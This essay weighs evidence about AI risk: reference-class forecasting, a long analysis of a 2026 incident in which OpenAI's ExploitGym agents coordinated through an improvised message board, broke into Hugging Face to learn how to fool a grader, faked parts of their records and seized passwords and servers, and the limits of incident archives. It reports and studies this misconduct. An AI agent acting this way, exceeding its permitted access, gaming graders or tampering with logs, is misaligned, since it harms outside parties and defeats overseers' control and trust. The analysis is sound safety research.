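Franklin thinks it is simpler to find the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. One of his examples is a New York court that had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through an airport on seven earlier trips. The court used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but data on toll collectors would have been little help in estimating how much he smuggled. However, Franklin's method runs into the same problem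 as the Texan philosopher example when too few cases share all the relevant features.

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argued in 2025 that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions at once. Suppose two statistical models each give every agent run a probability of breaking a limit. Both fit the data in every class checked so far, but they often disagree about particular runs. Roth and Tolbert collect the runs for which one model gives a clearly higher probability than the other, and treat them as a new reference class. If the models' average predictions for this class are 16% and 6%, and agents broke a limit in 15% of the runs, then the model that predicted 6% is wrong and can be corrected.

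Every correction reduces a model's average squared error. That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to stop. When they do, the two models give nearly the same probability for nearly every case. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points could bring two reasonably good models to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

A tolerance of five percentage points is far too coarse for rare harms. Under Roth and Tolbert's formula, a tolerance 100 times finer requires ten million times as much data if the models' initial errors are the same. The result also assumes that the data come from the same population as the cases to be predicted, which is doubtful when each year's agents differ from the previous year's. They also accept that a single prediction remains as open to dispute as before. Their method could help a company that monitors millions of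 similar runs, but it would not help two experts who disagree about one unprecedented event.

### Does extinction have a reference class?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a suitable class of cases for estimating the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They contrast this with car insurance, where insurers have good data on similar drivers and their estimates might vary by perhaps 20% depending on the data they use. Political events are harder to classify. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much harder still to classify, though they call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind".

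To estimate AI risk, forecasters have tried several classes of past events, including animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they cite, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%.

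Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, did the exercise systematically and was more encouraged by it. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The starting probability that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chose and combined the classes. The probability that AGI would control the resources people now control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas Groff concluded that there is a non-speculative case for concern, although most of the classes did not make extinction more likely than not.

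The highest of the extinction figures is about 1,700 times the lowest, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such estimates depend mostly on the choice of class. The figures for control vary only twelvefold, so the answers to some questions about AI seem to depend less on that choice. But if no class is suitable, very low estimates have no more statistical support than high ones, and an official who dismisses the risk as one in a million also needs a reason.

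Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of asteroids suggests how they could be shown to be wrong about this. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. To do the same for AI, researchers would need records of losses of control of varying severity, and a stable relation between severity and frequency. They could fit that relation to minor events and use it to predict the frequency of events ten times worse. If several such predictions succeeded, extinction forecasts would have the beginnings of a reference class. The predictions would have to keep succeeding, though, because the asteroid method relies on fairly constant physics, while AI systems and their safeguards change every year.

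### Is AI like electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on earlier technologies to judge how quickly AI will change society. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI with electricity. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. A new capability affects society through products, working habits, organisations and laws, all of which change slowly. They deny that they are sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" ones and say only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, but that advice still uses those technologies as a reference class.

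This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of the industrial revolution as a class for extinction forecasts, because a class of cases can suit one outcome and not another. The history of electricity is relevant to how fast businesses adopt a new tool. It has little bearing on whether people can keep control of a system that makes plans, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can.

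Critics say that the comparison assumes what it should prove. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, because slow adoption shows more about institutions than about what they are adopting. Taken to its limit, the argument from continuity would also rule out any change greater than all previous ones, and such changes have happened. oliviahelens also argues that every earlier technology assisted human thought, whereas AI emulates it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the adoption of AI to that of personal computers, but oliviahelens thinks that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer comparisons, and all of these took off in years rather than decades.

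The critics are right that the historical record can't show whether this difference matters. Franklin's method tests whether a feature matters by comparing cases that have it with cases that lack it, and no earlier general-purpose technology could pursue a goal over many steps by its own decisions. But the lack of past cases counts equally against anyone who is sure that the difference will be decisive. If AI is in a class of its own, it has no precedents, so a forecast of rapid transformation needs some other support.

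Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance fast, so they don't count a new breakthrough in capability as evidence against their view, or a disappointing model as evidence for it. They do make two predictions that could fail, which are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

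The two predictions need to be defined carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor allow the human side to be a team with simple automated tools, and they hold that human ability includes mastery of tools, including AI. oliviahelens objects that if the unit of comparison is a person plus AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person. Fixing the permitted tools in advance would deal with this objection. Measuring the delay between a new capability and its widespread use in hospitals, courts or factories would test the electricity comparison more directly. AI would not belong in the same class as electricity if that delay shrank from decades to months, especially if AI systems were themselves removing the obstacles to adoption.

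### Do today's systems belong with future ones?

A third position is that today's AI systems belong to a different class from the ones people should fear. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) placed the feared systems in the same class as humans. People model the world, plan, deceive one another and fight over small differences in values, and a system that did these things with more than human ability would be very dangerous. Ruthenis held that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not plan secretly as people do. On this view, their good behaviour shows only that they are outside the dangerous class. Studying them would reveal little about the systems inside it, just as studying gorillas' brains would be little help in winning a philosophical argument with a person.

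If Ruthenis is right, the behaviour of present models, good or bad, is almost no evidence for or against claims about later systems (its Bayes factor is close to 1). Someone who dismisses a year of obedience by AI agents for this reason can't treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as strong evidence about superintelligent AI, unless they can explain why misbehaviour is evidence about later systems and obedience isn't.

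A commenter on the post thought that "nearly no data" was an overstatement. The commenter agreed that ordinary chatbots' failure to cause catastrophes is little evidence about much more powerful systems, but expected careful experiments on current models to yield significant evidence. The two classes might also overlap. The commenter saw about a 15% chance of AI that could automate research while doing all its serious planning in readable text, in which case what researchers learn from reading current models' reasoning would remain useful. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by the argument.

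Ruthenis also claimed that the same limits make language models safe and stop them from making great scientific discoveries. Observation can test this claim. Asked what would count as evidence against it, Ruthenis described an AI that meets an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software, recognises it, works out new theory and finishes the job. The AI would have to do this routinely, be built much like current models and keep their safe properties.

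AI has since produced important new mathematics. oliviahelens mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. This makes Ruthenis's division harder to defend, however one classifies the new systems. If they still lack the capacity for hidden plans, then the limit that made them less dangerous did not prevent them from making important discoveries. If they have acquired that capacity, then some existing systems belong to the dangerous class, and experiments on them are relevant. Ruthenis could answer that a proof in one field does not meet the original post's standard, which was founding new fields unaided. That answer keeps the division but moves the boundary closer to the systems Ruthenis feared, which makes it harder to say that present systems provide almost no data.

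Developers could test the division more directly each time they build a more capable model. They would measure how often existing models break limits under set conditions, predict the rate for the new model, and check whether the prediction errors grow with the gap in capability. Consistently small errors would be a reason to put both generations in one class. A sudden large error would support Ruthenis's view, but developers would discover it only once the new model was running.

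## What one well-investigated incident can show

Most reports that a drug has harmed a patient prove little, because people who take drugs also fall ill for other reasons. But Aronson and Hauben (2006) argued in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that one well-documented case can sometimes establish that a drug causes a harm, without a later study to confirm it. Their conditions for such a case are a useful standard for the break-in at Hugging Face, which both OpenAI and outside researchers have examined in detail.

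### When one patient is enough

The traditional way to test whether a drug is causing a patient's symptoms is to stop it, see whether the symptoms go away, then give it again and see whether they come back. Many illnesses happen to clear up around the time a patient stops taking a drug. Far fewer also return when the patient starts again, so a return is much more probable if the drug is the cause. Doctors can strengthen the test by sometimes giving a placebo and not telling the patient which is which.

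Aronson and Hauben added four kinds of case that don't depend on timing. Sometimes the damage consists of the drug itself, as with a urinary stone made almost entirely of the drug. Sometimes the place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a cancer drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue nearby. Doctors can also reproduce some reactions under controlled conditions. If a drug seems to have made someone's skin sensitive to light, they can put it on small patches of skin, expose only some of them to ultraviolet light, and compare the results with patches that had the light without the drug. And when a live vaccine has infected a patient, a laboratory can show that the microbe in the patient is the one in the vaccine. In all these cases the finding would be very improbable if the drug or vaccine hadn't caused the harm, so the Bayes factor is large.

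Even this kind of evidence has limits. A stone that contains only a little of the drug may have formed for some other reason and picked the drug up later. Some injected drugs come in cartridges with latex parts, and a patient who reacts may be allergic to the latex, in which case the reaction shows that the product caused harm but not that the drug did. Aronson and Hauben say that even when the diagnosis is certain, it takes further studies to find out how large the risk is. In the terms used above for AI risk, one patient can prove a possibility claim but can't establish a rate. *Case Reports as Evidence in Pharmacovigilance* (2014) adds that single cases can help explain how a reaction works.

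### The break-in and its investigators

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. After a security problem interrupted the tests, OpenAI restarted them on 7 July 2026 with tens of thousands of agents. These agents should have had no open internet access and no contact with one another. On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that gave them passwords, some private data and control of some servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

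OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of two accounts that appeared on 26 August, identifies four patterns of misbehaviour. The agents looked for unintended ways to earn a high score (known as reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also blamed itself for running the tests without the standing instructions, safety filters and monitors that it uses with its public products.

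The other account came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Investigators usually know far less about what a human burglar was thinking. There was too much material for anyone to read in full, so the team left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The other 95% ran an unreleased research model, which the team could not question because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

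### From stealing answers to studying the examiner

The first reports attributed a simple motive to the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to pass the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said they broke in to steal the answers. Most of the published arguments about what the incident meant date from this period.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. So they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and they could have submitted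 their flags at the start.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI analyst classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader or get its code, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these judgments carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed some interest in the grader and 89 some interest in solutions or records. OpenAI's account of the same day agrees that most agents already had the right flag but still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, so the early reports were more incomplete than false.

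The correction matters because it changes which systems we should expect to be at risk. Agents that break in to steal answers threaten the places where people keep answers, while agents that break in to learn how they will be judged threaten anything involved in the judging, which could include the systems that monitor agents for misbehaviour. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% managed to fake small parts of them, apparently to test the method.

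### The break-in as a drug case

OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough version of the test in which a drug is stopped and then restarted. Its agents had been using an earlier message board since May. In early July the company paused some of its evaluations and rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day there were two new boards. The agent that started the more popular one didn't know about the other. This makes it very hard to regard the communication as a fluke.

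But OpenAI had withdrawn and restored many things together, including the model, the impossible tasks and the very large budgets for reasoning. The return of the behaviour shows that this combination caused it but, as with the latex cartridges, doesn't show which part was responsible. The research model also wasn't a fresh subject, since OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the earlier board existed.

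In a check much like matching a microbe to a vaccine, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because the transcripts record both the agents' reasoning and their actions, it is unlikely that a person was secretly directing the attack.

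OpenAI also tried to reproduce the incident under controlled conditions. Its technical report describes a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI added the instructions and supporting software from one of its public products. This is the best causal evidence in either account, because it compares cases that differ in a known way. However, it covers only the effect of the instructions and software, and OpenAI has not published a similar comparison between models with different training. The experiments may also have used a different model, since OpenAI had shut down the main research model.

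### Four names for one event

People who agreed on most of these facts still disagreed about what kind of event it was. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. On this view, training that rewards success gives agents goals of their own, and those goals don't include the limits people took for granted. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said the company "lost control of its AIs".

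*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued that complex systems will have accidents however well people manage them. The foundation compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. It considers such accidents inevitable, but "a gift" when investigators can understand them.

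The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the agents got out "because someone left the door open". She quotes Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and denied that any agent had gone rogue, since ExploitGym's tasks require hacking.

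Others accepted that the agents had misbehaved but denied that this made them a "rogue AI". In his post, Alexander credits this distinction to Samuel Hammond, who reserves the term for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, thought the system was "just trying to cheat on a test", though he also wanted the industry to treat the event as a wake-up call. Two experts interviewed for Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* disagreed about the word. Alan Woodward, who studies cybersecurity, said the system had done what it was asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal.

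### Misaligned agents or an open door

Klonick mainly explains why nothing stopped the agents, and Alexander mainly explains why they tried. The two explanations are compatible, though they seem to compete, because a break-in happens only if someone attempts it and nothing stops them. The table gives invented probabilities of an event like this one in four situations.

| | Weak enclosure | Strong enclosure |
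| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents apt to break limits | 40% | 5% |
| Agents not apt to break limits | 2% | 0.1% |

If an observer starts out thinking that all four situations are equally likely, the break-in raises the probability that the agents are apt to break limits from 50% to about 96%, and the probability that the enclosure was weak from 50% to about 89%. If an audit then proves that the enclosure was weak, the probability that the agents are apt to break limits falls only from about 96% to 95%. Proof of a weak enclosure would count heavily against Alexander's reading only if agents that respect limits often left weak enclosures and attacked whatever was outside.

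Evidence about how much each cause contributed doesn't require us to choose between them either. If the missing instructions and software made attacks 100 times as likely, the excess-risk formula implies that 99% of the attacks under test conditions would not have happened had the instructions and software been in place. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. If nothing else about the unsolved tasks explains the difference, the same formula gives them a share of about 98%. The shares add up to far more than 100% because removing either cause could have prevented the same attack. A comparison of training methods might give a third large share. So Klonick can be right that ordinary precautions would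 have prevented the break-in without Alexander being wrong about the agents.

Newport and Woodward's version is a real rival to Alexander's, because if the agents did what OpenAI asked, they weren't breaking limits. The attack itself is a poor test of this, since an agent would attack Hugging Face just as readily whether it believed it had permission or knew it didn't. The instructions and the transcripts are a much better test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, the investigators found many agents remarking that what they were doing was unintended, and none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". A few agents refused to join in for this reason. The samples are small, but such remarks would be strange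 from agents that thought they had permission.

### Bad luck, bad management or a bad disposition

OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as "an outlier scenario", a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. This is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, though he calls such accidents normal because complex systems keep producing these coincidences.

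If the break-in resulted from a rare coincidence, similar behaviour should have been scarce in other runs, but if the agents had a general disposition to get round obstacles, it should have appeared whenever they met one. Earlier incidents at OpenAI support the second explanation. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet by attacking an internal system. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common as training went on, and that such behaviour had sometimes been rewarded. The break-in was unusual in scale, but smaller versions of the same conduct had been appearing for two months on tasks unrelated to hacking.

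Perrow's followers can accept all this. Broken tasks and software faults are ordinary conditions in a large company, and an agent that responds badly to ordinary conditions will have accidents regularly. They can't easily say, though, that good management would have made no difference this time. An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's report as an account of warnings the company missed or failed to act on. A break-in after ignored warnings is much more likely under careless management than under flawless management, so this evidence favours Klonick over the foundation.

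OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Even if the claim is right, one preventable accident doesn't refute Perrow's thesis that some accident will eventually happen however well a system is managed.

OpenAI's response will make it harder to tell whether the agents or their surroundings mattered more. The company is strengthening its enclosures, adding monitors and changing how it trains its models all at once, so a year without another incident would not show which change had worked. A better test would run the original model and a retrained one many times on the same impossible tasks, in a sealed copy of the old environment. If the retrained model stopped and reported that a task was broken while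 the original looked for a way out, that would be good evidence that training was the cause. OpenAI did not report results from such a test when it announced its corrections in August 2026.

### Short of a rogue AI

A system trying to escape human control permanently would have reason to hide from people. In these transcripts, agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. The agents tampered with records to fool the automated grader. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents assumed the service was down and decided to wait. This behaviour is quite probable if the agents were cheating on a test and improbable if they were following a plan to get free, so it favours Hammond's milder category.

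The strength of this evidence depends on how much the investigators would have noticed. Successful concealment leaves no trace, and a model that took part in the incident did much of the searching. Wijk and colleagues reply that agents capable of hiding completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind, and the investigators found only small trials. The inquiry also covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the next six days, during which agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

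In one respect, Marcus's description now looks too mild. He took comfort in thinking that the system had not built a goal for itself. OpenAI later found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help others. "Cheating on a test" doesn't fully describe this behavior, though it is still far from a plan to evade human control.

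Alexander had asked in the post whether the agents would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest route. The transcripts give a partial answer. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. That scruple is strange in the middle of a break-in, and one exchange can't show how reliable it is. The questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although The Decoder reports that METR had listed this among the things a full investigation should establish.

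### Does this kind of misalignment threaten human control?

Alignment researchers have argued over how much this matters to the larger fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. The less worried ones point out that the agents were focused on one test and had no long-term goals. They argue that such agents don't sabotage safety research to win later, and that because they have little reason to avoid being caught afterwards, people will probably get more warnings.

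Their critics accept this description and still see a danger. They call such agents score-seeking, meaning they do whatever will get a high mark from the grader, regardless of instructions or side effects. If developers relied on score-seeking agents to solve safety problems, they might get work that only looked successful. A capable enough agent might also find that the surest way to a high score was to take control away from the people who set the score. The agents in July got past the defences they met without much hesitation, and the critics see no reason why more capable agents would hesitate at larger ones.

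The break-in supports this argument's premise by showing that agents of roughly this kind exist. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that such agents would seize control if they could, because these agents never faced that choice. Someone who accepts that conclusion and someone who rejects it could both have expected agents stuck on impossible hacking tasks to look for a way to cheat, so the Bayes factor between the two views is close to 1.

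The critics also argue that OpenAI's training had probably never rewarded agents for breaking into another company, so the agents must have been willing to try something quite unlike what they had learned. Taking control from humans would then be one more unfamiliar step. OpenAI's later report weakens this argument somewhat. In May, agents in training had already used other people's exposed passwords to get into Hugging Face accounts while looking for a missing file. The July attack was much larger and more skilful, but it was less unlike the agents' behaviour in training than it had seemed.

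One detail counts against the less worried side. A purely score-seeking agent would presumably report another agent's cheating if its own score depended on doing so, which is why developers hope to use AI models as monitors. But Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six of the agents in July even considered alerting a human, and none did. This doesn't show that the same model would cover up for others if its job were to watch them. That would be fairly easy to test. The results of retraining will be harder to interpret. If OpenAI penalises a score-seeking agent for attacking outside companies, the agent may learn only that this particular trick lowers its score. Good behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of task would therefore be much better evidence that retraining had worked than good behaviour on ExploitGym.

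### Which claims the break-in settles

The incident shows that AI agents can break out of an enclosure, cooperate on a large scale when their developer meant to keep them apart, and attack another company without being told to. They can do so even while noting in their reasoning that it is outside their task. One could still quibble over whether OpenAI believed the enclosure was secure. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the enclosure, but some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

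The evidence moderately supports the claim that training agents to pursue goals makes them more likely to break limits. Most of that support comes from the training records, which show that misconduct earned rewards and became more common. Relatively little comes from the break-in itself, and there is still no comparison with a similar model trained differently.

The event is very weak evidence of how often agents will attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that took part in the attack were at most 3.5% of the total. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours before it began, more than 90% joined. Neither figure applies to an agent booking flights with its usual instructions and monitors. The agents also copied one another, so it isn't clear whether to count one event or 700. If the rate under test conditions were 3.5% and normal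 safeguards cut it a hundredfold, a million runs on equally frustrating tasks would produce 350 attacks. Nobody knows how often ordinary work is that frustrating.

The incident should change forecasts of a permanent loss of control least, and the size of the change depends partly on what the forecaster already believed. Alexander thought nothing about the incident was conceptually new, since AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. Suppose someone had given such a break-in a 95% chance if AI is on course to escape human control and an 80% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then about 1.2, which raises a 10% probability of losing control to just under 12%. Someone who had thought a break-in very unlikely unless AI was on that course would have to raise their estimate much more.

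## What collections of incident reports can show

Archives of AI incidents, the largest of which hold thousands of events, prove many claims that something can happen and allow useful comparisons between kinds of incident. A single break-in can't establish a rate, and the archives can't yet either, mainly because of how incidents get into them.

### From news story to labelled event

Nearly all the main collections start from news. Contributors send reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors decide which reports describe the same event. The AIAAIC repository, which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, also relies on human editors. The OECD's monitor is automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those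 about the same event.

The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It runs a language model over the reports to give each incident a risk type and a severity score. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the method. The risk types come from the MIT Risk Repository, which has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

The AI Incident Database displays these labels for 988 incidents. Misuse is the largest domain, with 283, followed by AI system failures and limitations, with 261. All but eight of the latter are in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", meaning a system did its job badly. The other four subdomains, which include AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, have eight between them. The archive therefore has almost no cases of the kind most relevant to the claim that agents break limits. Such cases may have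 been rare, or journalists may not have heard of them.

### What researchers have found in the archives

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection, built from 683 million news records. The team kept 264,776 reports of specific events and used software to judge which pairs of reports described the same event. In an early version, report A joined report C whenever both matched report B, and more than 260,000 reports merged into a single incident. The team then required every report in a group to match every other, which produced 54,386 incidents. In a test on 351 known incidents, this stricter rule found 476, or 36% too many. The model that classified the whole collection agreed with experts about an incident's risk level only 54% of the time, with four levels to choose from.

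*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and counted 9,001 incidents. RiskNet's total for roughly the same decade is six times as high, partly because RiskNet draws on different news. About two-thirds of its event reports come from one commercial collection of Chinese articles.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, so the team compared the incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They counted a warning as a match if it had the same MIT subdomain as the incident. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies disclosed the relevant type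 of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

These results depend on whether incidents and passages with the same label concern the same subject. To check this, the team had two language models independently read 94 incidents that the method had counted as disclosed, next to the matching passages. Each model found that the passage described the harm in 89 cases, though almost half of the valid matches relied on general warnings such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed." One false match paired Tesla's underperforming factory robots with warnings about its cars, because both were labelled "lack of robustness". This check could reveal false matches but not warnings that the method had overlooked. When the team used the seven broader domains instead, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed fell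 from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures.

The study measures the share of recorded incidents that companies had warned about. This avoids the usual problem with incident counts, because the share can be calculated without knowing how many AI systems are in use. The difference in this share between types of incident is more trustworthy than the overall figure of one half. If journalists report system failures more often than social harms, the overall figure will be wrong, but the share within each type could still be right.

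Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with the risks that researchers list and the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models. Malicious use made up 22% of incidents and 17% of researchers' risks, but only 4% of developers' mentions. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of researchers' risks and 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues interpret the lower share of malicious use in researchers' lists as a blind spot, and the higher share of social harms as foresight, since slow harms rarely make the news. Both interpretations may be right, but the percentages can't confirm them, because a harm with few reports may be either rare or hard to report. The developers' figures also include a lot of copied text, since 96% of the risk sections in model cards were exact duplicates.

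Other researchers have used the archives to study how harm occurs. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where it is used. Starbucks, for example, used a scheduling program that cut costs but left workers with unpredictable hours. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failures in 89 of them. In 48 cases, the reports didn't show whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

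Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by hand. When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the advice as wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable for working out what could go wrong, but it means some of the harms they counted may never have happened.

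### Why a count is not a rate

Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database added 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and suggests that the recent surge shows prevention may be falling short. But people were also using AI more. If incidents double while use quadruples, the risk of an incident per use falls by half.

Some researchers have tried to turn incident counts into rates. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that incidents are increasing in number but not as a share of all AI-related events in the news. That share could stay constant while the risk per use rose or fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that an index of incidents has fallen relative to AI usage. It also warns that public interest in AI increases reporting, while journalists lose interest in incidents as they become routine. This loss of interest could lower the index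 without any improvement in safety.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages that a harm must pass to enter an archive. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The archive then has to pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition. Differences at each stage multiply. In an invented example, if 70% of one kind of harm passes each stage, about 12% reaches the archive. If 40% of another kind passes each stage, about 0.4% does, so the first kind would appear in the records almost thirty times as often even if both were equally common.

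Collections of incident reports are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone can report. None of the study's incidents includes a child's own account.

Even when a harm reaches an archive, it can be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents affecting workers. The OECD monitor listed 600 in the United States over 19 months, but it used the same label for people whose jobs AI had changed and for people who build AI. Entertainment was prominent, partly because the Hollywood strikes had received so much coverage. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches and found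 57 about labour. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while a search for "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. An official who searched for only one of these words would get a poor estimate of even the recorded harm to workers.

### Harm that has to happen first

Legal definitions leave out more incidents. California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see the theft but never learn what the thieves did next.

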